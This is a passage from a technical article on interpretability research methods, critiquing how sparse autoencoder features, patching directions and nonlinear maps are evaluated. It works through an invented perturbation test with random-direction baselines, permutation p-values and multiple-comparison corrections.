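where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Up to 36% of the squared length is then learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. This is correct, but a vector doesn't have to reach a feature to affect it. One that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach an alignment of 0.6. In SteerCheck, random directions with alignments well below that already had most of the sycophancy vector's effect.

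The team also tested stricter limits. The table shows the largest part of each vector that could be learned, along with results for the trained SAE and for a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
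| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the editing score changes as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But it falls by a further 0.12 when the vectors are completely fixed. The scores are noisy, but the simplest reading is that even a small learned part accounts for much of the editing score.

Fully frozen vectors can still produce edits because each edit uses many of them at once. By the earlier formula for chance alignments, the nearest of 73,728 random vectors to a given feature has an alignment of only about 0.1, so single vectors are poor copies of features. But with 160 active features per token, switching from "Paris" to "Tokyo" can change up to 320 values, and the best combination of 320 random vectors has an alignment of about √(320/2304), or 0.37, with any chosen direction. The trained encoder can improve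 on this by activating the vectors that suit each token, and the trained mask then selects the useful ones. The editing score therefore measures the dictionary, encoder and mask together, so a good score isn't evidence that any single vector is a unit of the model.

Restricting the edit to a handful of vectors would be a harder test, because a random dictionary can't form good combinations from so few. Another useful baseline would keep each soft-frozen vector's 0.8 component along its starting direction, replace the learned 0.6 component with a random perpendicular one, and retrain the encoder. If the score dropped to the frozen level, the learned component would be responsible for the match with trained SAEs.

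An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

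### Directions that work only under intervention

The three-value network described earlier has a direction that passes a patching test although the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues explain why larger networks should contain many such directions. Take two perpendicular directions: a varies with the concept, but the next weights erase it, and b affects the output but normally stays constant. Combine them into

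v = (a + b)/√2.

If the amount along a differs by δ between two prompts, the amount along v differs by δ/√2. Patching that amount moves the activation by δ/√2 along v, and therefore by δ/2 along b. The patch has its effect through this movement along b, even though the difference between the prompts comes from a.

An MLP layer can contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 values, which the next matrix compresses to 768. At least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the output, and many of them will vary with any given concept.

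A search for effective patches tends to find these combinations. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. They tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so it wasn't merely fitted to the training sentences. But testing on held-out sentences can't reveal this problem, because a and b behave the same way on new sentences.

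Randomizing a layer's weights can reveal when the choice of basis flatters a method. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in its activations that affected the model's choice of name, and the effect was even stronger. Finding such a direction in that layer is therefore no evidence that the model learned to store the name's position there.

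Wu and colleagues reply that these directions are real properties of the network. They compare the three-value network to the computation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, one of them hidden by a cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept this description but think it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model contains a meaningful pair of cancelling copies. The random-weights result supports their objection. The direction is a real discovery about what someone can make the network do, but it is misleading about where the trained model keeps its information.

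Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction only needs to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

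They also criticise the measure of success, because a patch can remove about half of the model's preference without changing its answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that partial effects still matter because several components often share a task, and three that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer. Both arguments are sound, so it makes sense to report both the change in preference and the share of changed answers.

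The two groups agree about the residual stream. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found a direction there whose patches produced the intended name in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues also had evidence for their residual-stream direction that didn't depend on patching. Certain attention heads in later layers copy the right name, and the researchers calculated which change to the stream would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The result had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction from the search, far above chance. At the last token, all information from earlier layers must also pass through the stream, so no normal route bypasses the patched activation.

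### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only choose linear directions. Newer methods first transform the activation with a nonlinear map, edit one of the new values, and transform it back. This may find features that no single direction represents, but a flexible enough map can itself create the structure that the method is meant to find.

One test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem. It checks whether a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Adding 17 + 25 to get 42 requires a carry from the units column, while 30 + 47 has no carry. If a method replaces the carry value in the first sum with the value from the second, a model that uses this algorithm should answer 32. The method passes if its edit produces that answer.

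A model could instead memorise every sum and never compute a carry. A flexible map can still label the activation for 17 + 25 "carry 1, tens digits 1 and 2, units digit 2", and give the activation for 10 + 22 the same label but with "carry 0". If we change the carry from 1 to 0 and transform back, we get an activation like the one for 10 + 22, and the model answers 32. The method passes the test even though the model has no carry variable.

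In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps also got a perfect score on the task with Mary and John when applied to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Testing on new inputs doesn't remove this risk, because a map that has learned to do addition itself will also work on new sums. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov et al., 2025) reports that one team made significant gains on this part of the benchmark with low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations. The gains were measured on private test data, which rules out simple overfitting. But the benchmark includes only models that already do a task well, so its scores don't show how often the same maps would succeed on a model that can't do the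 task. Refitting the maps on a network with random weights would measure this, and only the trained model's improvement over that baseline would count in its favour.

SAEs can also find features in randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing, according to a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that Korznikov and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that text is highly structured. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so some of its activation patterns will follow words or topics. The result undermines claims based on reading features. Whether it undermines claims based on pushing along them depends on what the test measures. Some directions in a random network will still have much larger effects than others, so a feature could pass a test that only measures the size of the effect. But a French feature couldn't pass a test that requires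 a push along it to produce more French text, because the network can't write French.

### Comparisons with weak rival bases

Researchers often compare a learned basis with principal components or raw coordinates, which are both easy to compute. Bushnaq and colleagues chose principal components as a minimal baseline for their method, and report finding SAE features easier to interpret than their own. A stronger baseline, or the same baseline applied at a better location in the network, can change the result.

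Mueller and colleagues compared several bases under the same rules. For each basis, they trained a mask to select the vectors that represent a given variable, then replaced those vectors' values with those from another prompt. DAS needed no mask because it learned directions for the variable directly. The score is the percentage of edits after which the model gave the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B when the variable is the answer to a multiple-choice science question.

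| Basis | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| Raw coordinates | 82 | 99 |
| Principal components | 78 | 98 |
| SAE features | 70 | 89 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude from the whole benchmark that SAE features are no better than raw coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. This is surprising because the architecture gives no axis of the residual stream a special role. But the score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask keeps, and hundreds of coordinates can together contain most of what represents the answer even if none of them is meaningful. The benchmark's baselines don't include a random rotation of the coordinates. If a rotated basis also scored around 82, the result would reflect the mask's freedom to keep many coordinates, not any merit of the coordinates themselves.

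The result is still some evidence against SAEs. Their dictionaries contain far more vectors than there are coordinates, and SAEs are meant to separate variables that coordinates mix together. If the SAE had done so here, a trained mask should have been able to find the right vectors. SAE features might still do better if each mask could keep only a few vectors, which is closer to how researchers use SAEs.

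DAS has the opposite advantage, since it trains its directions on the same kind of edit that the benchmark scores. The test uses new examples, so memorisation alone can't explain its lead, but DAS has more freedom than a mask that must choose from existing vectors. DAS has the highest average score over layers, but raw coordinates and principal components both beat it when each method is judged by its best layer. For a second variable, the correct answer's position among the choices, DAS leads on both measures, averaging 76, compared with 63 for coordinates and 64 for principal components. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field, and the results for the second variable support this for supervised methods.

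Where researchers measure the rival can matter even more. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the belief that a model's behaviour involves many neurons but few SAE features. They used sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". For each basis, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their averages. A basis does well if few units are enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb.

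Earlier comparisons used the output of each MLP block as the neuron basis, but its coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no special role in the architecture. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, just after the nonlinear function, where each coordinate is a neuron in the usual sense. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the necessary set of units about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap with SAEs.

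The rest of the gap came from how the units were ranked. The usual method estimates each unit's effect by averaging gradients over several steps, and these estimates can be noisy in deep networks. With a more accurate method, about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost perfectly, and neurons were about as efficient as SAE features trained on the MLP outputs. The better ranking helped those SAE features only slightly and didn't help SAEs trained on the residual stream. The earlier advantage of SAEs therefore depended on two choices that happened to favour them.

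Subject-verb agreement is a simple grammatical task, and SAEs may keep an advantage on tasks that involve more abstract concepts. Neurons also can't replace a basis for the residual stream, since they exist only inside the MLP blocks. But the fair baseline for an SAE on an MLP block is the block's own neurons after the nonlinearity, with the same ranking method and number of units. In the residual stream, a random rotation of the dictionary is a stronger baseline than the raw coordinates, because it preserves the number of vectors and the angles between them. Rotating only within the dimensions where activations vary most is stricter still, since the rotated vectors then keep most of the original vectors' advantage over isotropic directions.

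## A worked test, from the number of draws to the verdict

We follow one perturbation test from start to finish, using an invented team, dictionary and results. The team has trained an SAE with 16,000 dictionary vectors on an early layer of a language model of width 2,304, and claims that these vectors are units the model uses. We cite findings from real studies by author or title.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

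*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends, above all else, that researchers test specific hypotheses that could turn out false. "Units the model uses" isn't specific enough, so the team writes down three predictions before pushing along any learned vector:

1. **Mixtures.** An even mixture of two vectors needs a longer push than either vector alone. This fails if the 95% interval for the average exponent includes 2.
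2. **Content.** A reader who knows a vector's description can pick out the text that a push along it produces. This fails if it works for fewer than half of the vectors.
3. **Strength.** The vectors change the output at least 20% more than covariance-matched directions do.

The claim about units requires the first two predictions to hold. The team treats the strength of the effect as a separate claim, because a model can use a unit that has little effect on the output. If the team had not settled this in advance, it could have dropped whichever prediction failed.

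### Trial runs with known answers

The team first tries the procedure on a small network whose features it knows, like the denoising network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used. If the true features fail there, something is wrong with the procedure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found a fault of this kind while auditing SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, partly on artificial activations with known features. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) benchmark removes the SAE features most associated with a misleading cue and measures how much this helps a biased classifier. It gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones.

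The team then repeats everything, including SAE training, on a copy of the model with random weights. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights, several of whose principal components correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not effects that are large in any network, trained or not. The team needs the random-weights result as a baseline for those effects.

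### The sample, the push and the readout

The team draws 200 vectors at random from those that are live, meaning active at least occasionally on ordinary text. That is enough to estimate the share that passes a test to within about 7 percentage points. Testing only the most active vectors would bias the sample towards the most reproducible part of the dictionary. When EleutherAI, a research group, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order but from different random starting values, only 53% of the vectors in one had a close match in the other, and the most frequently active vectors were the most likely to have a match.

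For the strength test, the team adds each direction to the last token's activation and measures KL at the output, averaged over 60 prompts. Each push is 60% as long as the activation, a length the team chose using only random directions on 20 other prompts. The team also repeats the test at a tenth of that length, where the small-push formula should hold.

The comparison families are isotropic, covariance-matched and real-difference directions. The claim is about a dictionary, so each draw is a set of 200 random directions, and the team compares the average effect of the learned set with the averages of the random sets. (For a claim about one vector, a draw would be one direction.) With 320 sets from each family, the test takes about 11.5 million runs. Each run processes only one token, because the push changes nothing earlier in the prompt, so the test probably takes hours on one modern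 GPU for a model of this size.

### Why 100 draws are too few

If the learned set is no different from the random ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 sets, where B is the number of random draws. The probability that it ranks as high as it did, or higher, is

p-value = (1 + exceedances)/(B + 1),

where exceedances are random draws with an effect at least as large as the learned one's.

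Many researchers leave out both added ones and divide the number of exceedances by B. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) warns against this because the p-value is then zero whenever no draw exceeds the learned effect, and it stays zero after any correction for multiple tests. In the paper's example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each gives around 30 p-values of zero even if no gene has an effect. Testing all 16,000 dictionary vectors against 1,000 random directions in this way would likewise give about 16.

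The three families give three tests, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and no corrected value can be lower than the one before it. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/101, or 0.030. Luo and colleagues found that their vector couldn't have passed their first screen, however strong it was, because they used 100 draws and a level of 0.01. With 320 draws, the minimum is 3/321, or 0.0093. Their sycophancy vector had four exceedances in the sign-flipped family, for a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, so it failed there, though it would have passed with two.

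The team needs the correction if it reports each family's result separately, but not if it claims only that the vectors beat all three families. That claim requires passing all three tests, and if the vectors have no real advantage over one of the families, they would pass the test against that family by luck at most 1% of the time.

### Why prompts are not replicates

The strength test measures 200 learned directions on 60 prompts each, which gives 12,000 measurements but a sample size of 200. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest thing a researcher measures. The sample size is the number of experimental units. Researchers often confuse the two kinds of unit. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic,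 Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, and found that 46% had inflated the sample size by counting offspring instead of parents. In the strength test, the directions are like the parents and the prompts are like the offspring.

Suppose the average KL varies between vectors with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between prompts for the same vector with one of 0.15. The standard error of the overall average is then

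√(0.10²/200 + 0.15²/12,000) ≈ 0.0072.

If the team treated all 12,000 measurements as independent, it would get a standard error of 0.0016, less than a quarter of the true value. More prompts would barely help, since the standard error would be 0.0071 even with infinitely many. To halve the standard error, the team would need 800 vectors.

The standard error also determines how small an advantage the test can detect. With 200 vectors, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% advantage over covariance-matched directions at the 0.01 level. With 20 vectors, the advantage would have to be around 60% for the same chance of detection. Extra random draws don't change these figures much, because they make the p-value finer but add no learned vectors.

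### One set of data, two headlines

The strength test gives these invented results:

| Directions | Average KL | Random sets above the learned set | p-value | Holm-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.124 | | | |
| Isotropic | 0.031 | 0 of 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| Covariance-matched | 0.118 | 61 of 320 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Real-difference | 0.127 | 214 of 320 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A team that used only isotropic directions could report that dictionary vectors affect the model four times as much as random directions, while a team that used only covariance-matched directions could report that they affect it no more than random directions. Both teams would have correct numbers from the same learned vectors, prompts and push length, and would differ only in how they chose the random directions.

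The second headline describes the dictionary better. The advantage over isotropic directions is still 3.8-fold at a tenth of the push length, so it doesn't depend on crossing thresholds. It comes from where the vectors lie, and directions with the same covariance have it too.

The strength prediction fails. The learned vectors have 1.05 times the effect of covariance-matched directions, with a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 1.17, so the test was large enough to rule out the 20% advantage the team predicted. If the team had wrongly used the smaller standard error, the same 5% difference would have been more than three standard errors from zero, and the team would have reported a highly significant advantage.

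### The best of 200

One learned vector has an average KL of 0.82, seven times the average for covariance-matched directions. Only about 1 in 750 of those directions has an effect that large, but that may not be enough to call the vector a discovery.

But the team found the vector by looking through 200, so it must be compared with the best of 200 random directions. The best direction has a KL of about 0.66 in a typical covariance-matched set, and 0.82 or more in 74 of the 320 sets. The p-value is 75/321, or about 0.23, so the vector is unremarkable.

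With a smaller pool of single draws, the team would have missed this. If it had compared its 200 learned vectors with 320 random directions from the same distribution, the strongest of the 520 would have been a learned vector 38% of the time (200/520). To reduce that chance to 1%, the team would need 19,800 random directions, or 99 sets of 200.

The same rule applies when researchers search for the best match between two dictionaries. In Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, vectors from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average best alignment of 0.73 in a space of 128 dimensions. The best match among random vectors would be about 0.30 in that case, but only about 0.09 with 16,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions.

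If the team wants a list of vectors that stand out, rather than a verdict on the best one, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false entries. To limit that share to 10%, the team sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.10/200. Every vector up to that rank goes on the list. The p-values aren't independent, since they all use the same random directions, but *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the procedure still works with this kind of dependence. The procedure needs many draws, because with 320 random directions no p-value can be below 0.0031, so the list would contain either no vectors or at least seven.

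### Mixtures and content

For the mixture test, the team splits the 200 vectors into 100 pairs with low alignment. The average exponent is 2.25, with a 95% interval of 2.10 to 2.40, compared with 2.03 for pairs of real differences and 2.02 for principal components. An even mixture therefore needs a push about 4% longer than either vector alone. The team also mixes each first vector with the reverse of the second, using the reversed vector's own breaking point. The mixture again needs a longer push, so a quadratic response doesn't explain the result, and the first prediction passes.

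The content test uses new prompts and scales every push to a KL of 0.1. Before anyone sees the effect of a push, a language model writes a description of each vector from the texts that activate it most. A second model reads the description and five batches of output, one produced by pushing along that vector and four by pushing along other vectors in the dictionary, and picks the batch that fits best. Comparing against unpushed text would be too easy, since even random pushes often change text in ways a judge can describe.

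The judge picks correctly for 58 of 200 vectors, or 29%, where guessing would give 20%. If it recognised some vectors and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 11% of the 200 (between 3% and 19%, allowing for chance), so the second prediction fails by a wide margin.

This test's score would drop to chance if someone shuffled the dictionary vectors among the features, as it should in a test of the vectors. Some well-known benchmarks don't detect this shuffling. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's vectors this way, the score for describing features in words stayed at 0.790, and the score for classifying text from a few features went from 0.858 to 0.857. Both scores depend only on the features' activations, not on the vectors the SAE writes back. The editing score on RAVEL, the benchmark about facts, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

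So far, the team has only added vectors that the model wasn't using at the time. The team also needs to remove vectors where they are active, but a small effect from removal is hard to interpret. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction a probe had found and then trained a new probe on the edited activations. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removal reduced accuracy by nearly a third, yet the new probe recovered the depth perfectly. In a model that tracked whether a count was odd or even, removal barely reduced accuracy, and the new probe did as well as the old one. The information was still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

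For a claim about a particular vector, a large loss is still useful evidence that later layers use that copy of the information, but a small loss may mean only that they use another copy. When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe could find the information, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of the same dimension.

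### How much a new seed changes the score

The team has tested one dictionary from one training run, and both the test and the training involve random choices. Chanin measured the noise from the test by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the benchmark's random seed. The table gives some of the results. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and measures whether recognition of that class worsens more than recognition of other classes.

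| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation over seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, target facts changed | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that can be detected with 95% confidence from a single run of each. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation, which is the product of √2, because both scores are noisy, and 2.78, which replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For TPP, this difference is almost as large as the score. The combined RAVEL score varies much less between runs than its parts do, apparently because runs that change more of the target facts also disturb more of the others.

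Retraining adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. On nine metrics, including three versions each of SCR and TPP, every seed produced a different winner. If the winners were pure chance, this would happen on about 38% of the metrics, or about 13 of the 34. Stronger evidence of noise is that little of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant. Its share was large enough to rule out chance with confidence on only seven metrics, four of which measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. On the RAVEL measure of target facts changed, the share was 2%.

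The team trains a second dictionary with a new seed and repeats the test. The average KL is 0.119 instead of 0.124, a change almost as large as the first dictionary's lead over covariance-matched directions. The exponent is 2.19 and the judge picks correctly for 27% of vectors, so neither of the main results changes. Two seeds are too few to measure the noise precisely, but repeating the test can show when a result depends on one lucky run.

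### Reading the verdict

The table lists the main patterns that such a test can produce.

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Beats isotropic directions only | The vectors lie where the model is sensitive | Any directions with the same covariance would do as well |
| Also beats covariance-matched directions | The vectors have unusually strong effects for where activations vary | They may lean towards the top eigenvectors of F, and their mixtures may do as well |
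| Also beats its own mixtures, with either sign | The model responds to the vectors separately | Mixtures may need longer pushes because they leave the region of real activations |
| Beats mixtures but not covariance-matched directions | The model responds separately to vectors of ordinary strength | The same, and random mixtures of many vectors should then have been weaker |
| Large effect with the wrong content | The direction influences the output | The description is wrong, or holds only at another push size |
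| No difference in a test that could detect a 20% advantage | The advantage, if any, is probably smaller than that | A different layer or push size might show one |
| No difference in an underpowered test | Nothing either way | Too few vectors or too few draws |

To tell the last two rows apart, the team needs to know what its test can detect. Luo and colleagues recommend measuring this before drawing a negative conclusion, by running artificial directions of known alignment through the same test and recording the alignment at which they start to pass.

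The invented dictionary belongs in the fourth row, and most of its vectors also failed on content. As written, the team's claim that these vectors are units the model uses has failed. The team can report that the model responds to pairs of these vectors somewhat sooner than to their mixtures, that the vectors are no stronger than other directions with the same covariance, and that for roughly one vector in nine, a description based on what activates the vector predicts the effect of pushing along it. The team can't support the original claim by reporting only the vectors whose descriptions worked, because it identified them from the same outputs. It would have to choose them with one set of prompts and test them again on another.
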